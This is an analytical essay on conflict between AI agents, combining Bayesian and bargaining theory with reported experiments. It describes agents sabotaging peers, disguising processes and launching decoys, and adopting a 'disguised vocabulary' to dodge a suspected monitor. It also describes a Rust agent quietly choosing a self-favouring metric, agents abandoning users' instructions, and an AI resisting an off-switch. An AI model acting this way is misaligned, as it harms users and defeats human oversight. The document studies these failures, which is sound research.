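In Payne's war game, GPT-5.2's opponent saw an all-out nuclear attack and could not tell that an accident had enlarged it. Similarly, agents on a shared system often see what happened to their work but have to guess why, and the guess affects whether they repair the damage, write to the other agent or fight back.

### Three explanations for the same damage

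Suppose an agent repeatedly finds its work undone. The cause may be a hostile agent that wants it to fail, an agent that can finish its own task only by undoing this work, or a fault that is wiping the files. Before the trouble started, the agent put the chances of these causes at 5%, 15% and 80% respectively. The probability of this pattern of damage is 0.9 if either kind of agent is the cause, but only 0.05 if a fault is, because faults rarely hit the same files again and again.

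Bayes' rule multiplies each prior chance by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the products.

| Explanation | Prior chance | Probability of the evidence | Product | Chance after the evidence | If the agent never considers an incompatible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile agent | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 20% | 53% |
| Incompatible task | 15% | 0.9 | 0.135 | 61% | – |
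| Fault | 80% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 18% | 47% |

An agent that considers all three explanations puts the probability of hostility at about 20%. An agent with the same evidence that never considers an incompatible task gets 53% (0.045 divided by 0.085), with no mistake in its arithmetic.

An agent that overlooks the possibility of a conflicting task can start a fight. If locking the other agent out gains 3 units when it is hostile and loses 3 when it is not, a lockout is worthwhile only when the chance of hostility is above one half. An agent that considers only hostility and error puts the chance above one half and locks the other out, while an agent that also considers a conflicting task puts it lower and does not. Considering a conflicting task also gives an agent a reason to send a message. If sending one loses half a unit but prevents a loss of 2 units when the tasks conflict, the agent expects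 a net gain of about 0.7 units on average. An agent that has never considered a conflicting task would expect only to lose the half unit.

Further damage widens the gap between the two agents' estimates. If the same pattern recurs the next day, the first agent's estimate of hostility rises to 25% and the second agent's to 95%. The first agent's estimate can never exceed 25%, however long the damage continues, because it initially considered an incompatible task three times as likely as hostility, and both are equally likely to cause the damage. These calculations assume that faults occur independently each day. If a badly configured cleanup job deleted the files every night, the repetition would be poor evidence of hostility.

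To distinguish hostility from a conflicting task, the agent needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. A disguised process might be such evidence. If 90% of hostile agents hide what they are running, but only 30% of agents with an incompatible task do, finding a disguise after the first day's damage raises the chance of hostility from 25% to 50%. But agents under attack also have reason to hide. Once agents with incompatible tasks use disguises as often as hostile ones, finding a disguise leaves the chance at 25%. Fighting back may therefore destroy the evidence an agent needs to judge the other's motives, and it also makes the agent's own motives harder to judge.

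An agent that considers every explanation can still reach the wrong belief if it starts out too suspicious. With priors of 20% for hostility, 15% for an incompatible task and 65% for a fault, the same damage raises the probability of hostility to 52%. Psychologists call the tendency to read ambiguous acts as hostile "hostile attribution bias", and *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) uses language models to score a test of it in people. Mentioning an explanation would help an agent that had overlooked it, but would help much less if the agent had already considered it and expected malice anyway.

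### Three copies with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's experiment of August 2026 put agents in this situation by having three copies of a model translate one Python program into three different languages. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all of them could reach. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. In every episode, the true explanation for the other copies' behavior was a conflicting task.

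All the models soon interpreted the clash as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised what they were running. Some of the sabotage was automated, so it could continue without further decisions by the agent that started it.

The agents were partly right. The others did remove their work deliberately, but to finish a task rather than to make anyone fail. After the first round of sabotage, this difference became hard to see because each agent now had evidence of real attacks.

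Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | How the conflict ended | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out | Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 episodes ended this way or without a settlement |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer | Some episodes |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to some other arrangement | 98% of Mythos 5 episodes |
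| No settlement | The conflict had not ended after four hours | Dozens of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Mythos 5's observed rate of 98% is based on 120 episodes, so its true rate under the same conditions is probably above 94%. The rate could differ under other conditions.

### What came before a truce

In the episodes that ended well, the agents eventually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised, in text files or in the notes attached to code changes. They removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". By stating their instructions openly, the agents gave each other evidence that their tasks conflicted.

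Agents sometimes used force even when they read each other's motives correctly. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other two agents' access and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. An agent that understands another is only following different instructions can still lock it out, because its own instructions have not changed.

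Anthropic suspects that a truce depends on whether a model keeps considering what others think and how they will react, and whether it has the judgement to stop and defer to a human when instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do the first, and the second conflicts with the wish for agents that finish long tasks unsupervised. The experiment can't show which matters more. One way to find out would be to tell every agent at the start that the others have legitimate instructions for different languages. The sabotage would stop if the false belief were the main cause, and continue if the main cause were the agents' attachment to their own task.

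Some truces were bad for users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing a metric in order to win. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, conceded the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

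This truce was better than four hours of sabotage, but each user had asked for a particular language, and a human could have settled the matter by asking the users. The losing agents also needed to consider that an agent with no ill will can still have an interest in how the winner is chosen, which is easy to miss once negotiations begin.

Anthropic concludes that peaceable conduct is separate from other capabilities, since Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict. In some episodes they then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The outcomes don't fit this conclusion well, because the most capable model made peace almost every time and the older ones usually did not. The episodes do show that a capable model can use force early and effectively, which a count of final outcomes does not reveal. A handful of models from one company is too few to establish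 that peaceable conduct and capability are unrelated.

All the agents in an episode were copies of one model, which may have made both the misreading and the reconciliation more uniform than they would be in a mixed group. The models' developer ran the study, which used only one task. No agent was hostile, so a model that offered a truce to everyone would do very well, even though it could lose all its work to a real attacker. The 98% therefore measures how well Mythos 5 avoids mistaking harmless agents for attackers, but the study didn't test whether it would mistake an attacker for a harmless agent.

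### An accidental fight in a shared workspace

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an unplanned conflict between agents. Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same directory. They shared files, tools and a request limit. Many of them killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed, for example by disguising their processes or launching decoys.

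Instead of blaming a rival or a fault, some of the agents wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reading their reasoning and killing processes over certain keywords. They therefore began to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

This complicates the lesson of the worked example, because a longer list of explanations helps only if the agent weighs them sensibly. The false theory was also harmful because new vocabulary could not protect an agent from its neighbours but could make the agent's reasoning harder for people to check. An agent that mistakes a conflict with another agent for a restriction imposed by its operator may start to evade the operator.

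The account suggests that the agents were competing for the same resources, but not that their tasks conflicted. The remedy was therefore simpler than in the translation experiment, since separate directories and request limits would have removed most of the competition.

Anthropic observed one such case while monitoring internal use, and puts the behaviour at below 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Many of those outputs may have come from agents working alone, so the figure does not show how often agents fight when they share a workspace. The case also makes the 98% truce rate seem less like a fixed trait of Mythos 5, because the system card mentions no truce in this case although the model was the same. The agents in the translation experiment could leave notes in a codebase they were all reading, while the agents with maths problems may have had no obvious place to explain themselves.

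### Do models expect malice?

Evidence from stories about people suggests that language models tend to expect good motives, so a general suspicion of others does not easily explain the two fights. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. He reports the fraud in some versions of the story and keeps quiet in one. The models rated his possible motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of people who had read the same story.

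When the doctor reported the fraud, four recent Claude models rated his intent to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, rated it 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did across all versions.

The gap between people and Gemma was larger when nobody suggested any motives. In an earlier study, 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee reported his colleagues' misleading advice or stayed silent. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was at most 7%.

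Gemma appears to consider malice unlikely at first and to revise that estimate sharply when it has a reason. Agents on a shared server may do the same after the first file is deleted, but the settings differ in too many ways to be sure. A reader of a story has lost nothing and has no task to finish, the story is about people rather than unknown processes, and most of the models are different. A closer test would give the logs of a server fight to a model that had taken no part in it and ask why each agent acted as it did. If the model recognised the conflicting instructions in the logs but missed them when it took part in such a fight, the mistake would come from its position in the fight rather than from a general view of others.

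There is also no correct answer about the doctor's motive. The models' ratings are more charitable than people's, but people may be too suspicious.

Wu and Shi then tested whether Gemma's internal activations showed more suspicion of malice than its ratings did. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a motive from a model's activations, and put the probe readings and Gemma's ratings on a scale where 0 matches texts that state the opposite motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive outright. When the doctor reported the fraud to the authorities, intent to harm scored 0.16 on the probe and 0.01 in the rating, a gap that chance could explain. His sense of duty scored 0.66 on the probe and 1.26 in the rating, a gap that chance could not easily explain.

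So Gemma did not seem to be hiding suspicion, but its self-reports described better motives than the probes detected. An operator who asks an agent whether it trusts its partner may therefore get too favourable an answer. This inference is tentative because the internal readings come from one fairly small model, and a probe can miss a motive that the model represents differently.

### Noticing an informant that lies

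Agents that depend on others for information can make the opposite mistake and miss a hostile motive. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The researchers never told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

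Each model was compared with a simple policy that trusted every report and with one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

A listener can do well on this test without inferring any motive, because it should discount a broken sensor in the same way as a liar. The difference matters when the listener decides how to deal with the source, since a broken sensor needs repair, while a liar will adapt. The pattern of errors could help distinguish them. If one report in five affects a decision, a broken sensor's first three errors would all fall on such reports less than 1% of the time, whereas a liar would target those reports. Asking the listener why a scout had been wrong would show whether the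 listener had noticed this pattern.

*Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language-model agents handle attempts to influence them, reviews evidence that people are skilled at judging how accurate an informant has been, that this ability appears early in childhood, and that people also consider incentives. For instance, they find research less credible after learning that it was privately funded. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) uses "vigilance" to mean the link between how far a listener changes its mind and what it believes about the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. It interprets several known failures of language models as a lack of vigilance, including their tendency to agree with whatever a user already believes.

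Making agents more suspicious of everyone would create a different problem, as Anthropic's second test illustrates. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all of them knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. For the group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its private information was decisive, and the others had to believe it even though it contradicted what they all knew. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

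An agent that always sides with the majority will catch a lone scout who lies in its report, but it will also ignore a lone colleague who has a decisive fact. To tell the two apart, an agent has to consider the source's record, its incentives and whether anyone can check the claim. Anthropic found that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have incentives and that consensus is not proof, but that they often fail to act on this knowledge unless prompted. Anthropic also points out that people rely on courts, reputations and peer review to correct misplaced trust, and that agents so far have few such safeguards.

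### What agents are told about their partner

A designer can try to influence how an agent reads its partner by telling it who the partner is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did this in a two-player public-goods game. The game lasted 20 rounds, each player received 10 points per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves.

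In the first two studies this second statement was false, because GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The models were also asked to prioritise either collective welfare or their own payoff, or were given no goal. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed, on average, when it was told it was playing itself. In the cases shown, both players had the same goal.

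| Model | First study, collective goal | First study, selfish goal | Second study, collective goal | Second study, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The rise among selfish models in the first study makes sense if they expected a copy to do as they did. A contributed point returns only 0.8 points to the player who gives it. If the partner responds to each extra point by adding c points of its own, the return is 0.8 + 0.8c, so the player gains by contributing when c is above 0.25. A copy with the same instructions may well respond this way, and some models wrote that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

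Decision theories differ on whether an agent should count on a copy making the same choice when neither choice can influence the other. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action brings about, so in a single round it should ignore any match between the choices. Evidential decision theory favours contributing, because the agent can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's. Anthropic tests its models on such problems partly to learn how they may treat copies of themselves, and found that Mythos 5 continues a trend among recent models away from the causal theory's answers.

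The fall among models with a collective goal is harder to explain. An agent that values both players' points equally gains 1.6 from every point it contributes, whatever its partner does, so its beliefs about the partner shouldn't make it contribute less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning shows suspicion of the experimenters' motives instead. The prompt repeated the rules and the partner's name each round, and in one game the model's reasoning objected to a seventh reminder with "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing". However, such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, and every model except Llama 4 already showed a gap of two to three points in the first round.

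For the second study, the researchers reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning before each choice. They describe the differences as slightly less pronounced, but in the cases above the largest difference fell from 3.3 points to 0.6, and several changed direction. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the partner's stated identity.

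In a third study, four real copies of a model played one another. Claude Sonnet 4 with a collective goal contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew that it was playing copies, the reverse of its earlier response. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the study changed both the number of players and whether the statement that they were playing copies was true. Telling agents that they are working with copies does not reliably make them cooperate.

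Telling an agent about its partner can also change how well it expects the partner to reason. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game in which players guess a number between 0 and 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and players who follow the reasoning to its end guess 0. The researchers told models that their opponents were people or other AI models, and concluded that models consider themselves more rational than people. Such expectations can hurt cooperation even when an agent doesn't suspect malice, because when the last round is known, early cooperation depends on agents being unsure how far their partners will reason.

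People also adjust to what they believe about a partner. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. Once the players could communicate, even through a single exchange of messages, people cooperated with the AI no less than with a person. But their most common strategy was tit for tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the AI. An equal rate of cooperation can therefore hide a difference in trust, and the people who cooperated unconditionally left themselves open to exploitation.

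People's expectations about a partner's next move may matter more than whether the partner is labelled "human" or "AI". *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) compared choices under the two labels. Under both, nearly half of the participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. This does not prove that expectations drove the choices, because people who have decided to defect may assume others will too.

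A statement about an agent's identity is also only as reliable as its source. In Long and Teplica's first study, selfish models contributed up to 4.2 points more per round, depending on the pairing, because of a false statement about the other player's identity that they could not check. An agent that wanted to exploit such a model would have reason to claim to be its copy.

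## Why agents that could strike a deal may still fight: private information and commitment

Two agents that understand each other's motives perfectly can still fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as a puzzle, because a fight uses up part of what the two sides want. Both would do better with a deal that gives each side roughly what it expects to get from fighting, plus a share of what they save by not fighting. An explanation of a fight therefore has to show what prevented a deal that would have left both sides better off, not just that a side could gain by fighting.

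### The bargaining range

Suppose agents A and B both want a server's capacity, which they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with a probability of 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the capacity, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Both do better than fighting under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

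This interval, the bargaining range, runs from p − cA to p + cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of those costs. When one side is stronger, the range shifts but still exists. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to the whole prize, and B would still prefer a deal within it to a fight.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide the prize. The second assumption fails for some prizes, such as the codebase in Anthropic's translation experiment, which could end up in only one language. But Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the sides could compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a suggestion by the political scientist Robert Powell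 that the two sides simulate the fight, using a simulation they both trust, and give the prize to the simulated winner. A would still win with a probability of 0.6, but neither agent would suffer the losses of a real fight.

When the Mythos 5 agents held language tournaments, the losers accepted the results. But a self-interested agent that loses a lottery could still expect to gain something from a real fight, so it will accept the result only if something binds it to.

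### Private information and the reason to bluff

Now suppose that A and B each privately believe they have a 0.75 chance of winning. After costs, each expects 0.65 from a fight and will accept no less. Together they demand 1.3 of a prize worth 1, so no division satisfies both. If each put its chance at 0.55 instead, each would settle for 0.45 and a deal would be possible. A deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to less than 1 plus the combined costs, which is 1.2 here.

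Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a fight would go, so Fearon concludes that when their estimates differ, each side must know something the other does not. They could share what they know, but each has an incentive to misrepresent it because it gets a better deal if the other overestimates its strength.

He illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

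An agent may also be unsure how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose A makes one offer, which B can accept or reject. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 0.1 if B is tough and by 0.3 if it is not, and only B knows which. A tough B will accept a demand of up to 0.7, and a B that is not tough will accept up to 0.9. A can ask for 0.7 and be sure of peace, or ask for 0.9 and risk a fight, from which it expects 0.5. If A thinks B is 30% likely to be tough, the higher demand is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 on average. A self-interested A will therefore ask for 0.9 and run a 30% risk of a fight that both would regret. It will ask for 0.7 only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be tough.

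B cannot solve this problem by saying it is tough, because a B that dreads fighting would say so too. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, messages change neither A's demand nor the risk of war if A responds to each message with a definite demand. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, messages could tell the players apart because some of them mainly wanted to match the other's action. Here every B wants a smaller demand, so every B sends the same message.

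Private information may explain fewer wars than the theory suggests. If it often caused them, we would expect leaders to conclude that a rival who refuses to back down is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knows of no crisis in which a leader clearly did this, and he suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning. LLM agents could also reach different estimates from the same logs, in which case exchanging facts would do little to resolve the disagreement.

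In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreement to be especially likely between people and advanced AI systems. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict, and there are no past wars between the two to learn from. He adds that people who cannot imagine AI systems as independent agents may put their own chance of victory at 100%, which would leave little to bargain about.

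### When power is about to shift

Agents that agree about everything can still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose A and B share the server for two days, and each day's capacity is worth 1. The winner of a fight gets the server for the remaining time, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Today A would win with probability 0.3. Tonight its owner will move it to a stronger model, and tomorrow it would win with probability 0.9. Both agents know this.

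Tomorrow A will be able to demand everything, because B could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a fight. So the most A can offer B not to attack today is all of today's capacity, which is worth 1. B attacks because it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 from doing so, while A expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would do better if B got 0.7 of the server each day, which would give B 1.4 and A 0.6 in total. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise tomorrow.

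A smaller shift leaves room for a deal.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | B's share tomorrow if it keeps the peace | Most B can get over two days by keeping the peace | What B expects from attacking today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

This is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon stresses that B attacks because of the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack tomorrow. Neither agent has misread the other's motives, so exchanging honest messages would not help. The owner could help by delaying the upgrade or by upgrading both agents. A might also refuse the upgrade, since it would rather stay weak than face an attack today.

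Some deals are hard to strike because they would shift the balance of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a bargain over whether people can switch an AI system off, because a system that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. Giving the system a right to improve itself would make it stronger, and even a limited right would shift power a little.

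A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates another commitment problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A will then hold back only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.6. No peaceful division meets both conditions, because the advantage of striking first (0.25) is greater than their combined losses from fighting (0.2).

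Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages between states have rarely been large enough to rule out a peaceful deal, and that they more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. He also doubts that states would fall into pre-emption resembling a stag hunt, since two sides that both prefer peace could talk. But Baliga and Sjöström's work suggests that talk can fail when a few players who always attack also claim to be peaceful. On a shared server, where an agent can lock another out with one command, striking first may be a bigger advantage than it was for armies.

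### Agents that want the other to lose

So far both agents have wanted the server and regarded the fight as a cost. An agent may also value harm to the other for its own sake, which corresponds to a negative weight α on the other's payoff. If both agents have the same α, the bargaining range for A's share runs from

0.6 − 0.1 × (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 + α)/(1 − α)

| Weight on the other's payoff (α) | Shares for A that both prefer to a fight |
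|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| −1 | None; at exactly 0.60, both are indifferent |

Spite makes the losses from a fight seem smaller, because each agent counts the other's losses as a gain. It therefore takes much less overconfidence to rule out a deal between spiteful agents. At α = −0.5, a deal becomes impossible once the two agents' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 1.07, compared with 1.2 for self-interested agents.

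One spiteful agent doesn't rule out a deal. If only A has α = −1, it wants at least 0.6, and a self-interested B will still accept up to 0.7. More spite raises A's minimum towards 0.7 but never above it, because a deal that leaves B with 0.3 hurts B as much as a fight would on average and saves A the cost of fighting.

An agent that values fighting for its own sake is harder to satisfy. If A enjoyed a fight as much as it would enjoy a quarter of the prize, its expected value from fighting would be 0.75. B would rather fight than let A have more than 0.7, so no deal would be acceptable to both. Fearon sets this case aside in a brief remark because he assumes that states do not fight for pleasure.

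In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with two co-authors, Clifton considers pure spite unlikely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) Clifton also describes "unforgivingness", in which an agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept less than the settlement it prefers. Clifton worries more about milder versions of these motives, because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. They could arise by accident. For example, an agent whose training rewards it for finishing ahead of its rivals gains as much from lowering their scores as from raising its own.

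### Disclosure and binding commitments

If agents fight because they have private information and because nobody can enforce their promises, advanced agents may have less reason to fight than people do. Clifton suggests that AGIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies. Two AGIs might also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Agents can sometimes avoid a fight by proving their private information, even when merely stating it would not work. In the earlier example, a tough B that could prove its toughness would do so, and A would ask for only 0.7. A would conclude that a B that offered no proof was not tough, and would ask for 0.9. That B would accept, since it could expect only 0.1 from a fight. Neither type of B would fight, though the weaker one would have preferred to keep its weakness secret.

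Proving strength to avoid a fight doesn't work if the proof also reveals secrets the other side can exploit. Japan, for example, could not have proved its strength in 1904 without exposing its war plan. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which copies of the agents inspect each other and report back only what the agents need for a bargain, or one side discloses its secrets after the other has bound itself not to exploit them. Where agents can disclose information conditionally, a peaceful equilibrium always exists.

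Clifton gives three reasons why conflict might still occur. An agent that takes time to make itself transparent may fall behind less careful rivals. Agents may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another's minds or build trustworthy successors. And some agents may be so complex that others can only verify how they would act in a conflict by running a resource-intensive simulation.

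The first two reasons concern a period of transition, and today's LLM agents fit the second well. They can already lock each other out of a server, but they have no reliable way to inspect each other's aims. Partial progress might make matters worse, because an agent whose threats have become more credible may make more of them. Clifton reports this effect in unpublished models at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

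### Commitments made in haste

Agents with better ways to commit may still fight, because they can bind themselves to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B both know that any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than a fight. Before they talk, each can either bind itself irrevocably to a tough demand or stay flexible. A's tough demand is a share of at least 0.65, and B's is a share of at least 0.45. The table gives A's payoff first.

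| | B commits | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0.50, 0.30 (fight) | 0.65, 0.35 |
| **A stays flexible** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.40 |

This is a game of chicken. Each agent does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If each puts that chance at 40%, both commit and they fight. This happens even though each knows the other's strength and can make fully binding commitments, because each had to choose before it knew what the other would do.

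Each agent also has a reason to commit before the other does. If A commits first and B sees it, B's best reply is to give way, so A gets 0.65. Clifton compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who conspicuously throws out the steering wheel. Being able to watch each other can stop two agents from committing at the same moment, but it also gives them a reason to commit, since an agent gains nothing from a commitment the other can't see.

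Clifton suggests adding a fallback to each commitment, such as "if our demands clash, we use a second procedure". If both agents did this and the second procedure gave A 0.6, their tough demands would no longer lead to a fight. But they would have to agree on the procedure, and could clash over that too.

Another proposal reduces the harm from a clash rather than the chance of one. A designer gives an agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that the agent cares about as much as what its owner values. For example, if the agent cared as much about preventing a simulation of clouds as about protecting its owner's data, a blackmailer could get the same concessions by threatening to run the simulation as by threatening the data. If the blackmailer then ran the simulation, the owner would lose nothing of value.

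### Programs that read each other

Software agents can make one kind of binding commitment that people cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks a move. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

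*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) restates Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Suppose the two agents on the server do this, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program detects an exact copy and cooperates, so each agent gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The two self-interested agents cooperate in a single round, without the threat of later retaliation, because each one's cooperation depends on the other's code.

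This program's weakness is that it compares text, so it treats a copy with one extra space as a different program. If two owners both want cooperation but hire different programmers, their programs will defect against each other.

Oesterheld proposes a program that responds to what the opponent's program does, not how its code is written. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. The simulated opponent may run a simulation of its own, and so on. But each time Oesterheld's program runs, there is a 5% chance that it cooperates without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. When two copies meet, the innermost one cooperates and each level above copies it, so both cooperate. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far below the 3 it would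 get by always cooperating. Oesterheld's program works much like tit for tat, except that it copies the opponent's simulated move instead of its move in the previous round.

Other designs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and if they find one, they cooperate too. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them, as long as each can reason about the other's code. But the search takes computing time and may fail when the opponent's program is complicated.

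Reading each other's code lets agents trust each other, but they can still disagree over who gets how much. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* recounts Tennenholtz's theorem that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. On the server, each agent can secure 1. Two programs could therefore agree that B always cooperates while A floods the server half the time. A would average 4 and B 1.5, which is still more than B would get by refusing. If A's program accepted only this arrangement and B's program accepted only the reverse, both would defect, just like agents with incompatible commitments.

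### Language models that write the programs

An LLM agent makes its choices using numerical weights that other agents cannot read as a strategy. But it can write a short program that they can read, and let that program play for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025).

The researchers first checked whether models understand such programs. Each model read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with all the names in the code scrambled. Models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

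Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent that can recognise a conditional cooperator can decide to reciprocate. But their test doesn't measure this ability, because a program that always cooperates and one that plays tit for tat behave identically against a partner that always cooperates. To tell them apart, a model would have to predict what each does after a defection.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. In each of ten "meta-rounds", two agents submitted programs that then played ten rounds against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives:

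- *Payoff-maximising* agents sought only the highest score.
- *Cooperative* agents sought a high score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent wherever this helped.

The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that feinted with any frequency, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly defended themselves. The other two types exploited them, but the losses were moderate.

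The programs read their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simple strategies like tit for tat, which respond to past moves. So they seem to have cooperated mainly through the threat of retaliation rather than through the conditional commitments that distinguish program equilibrium.

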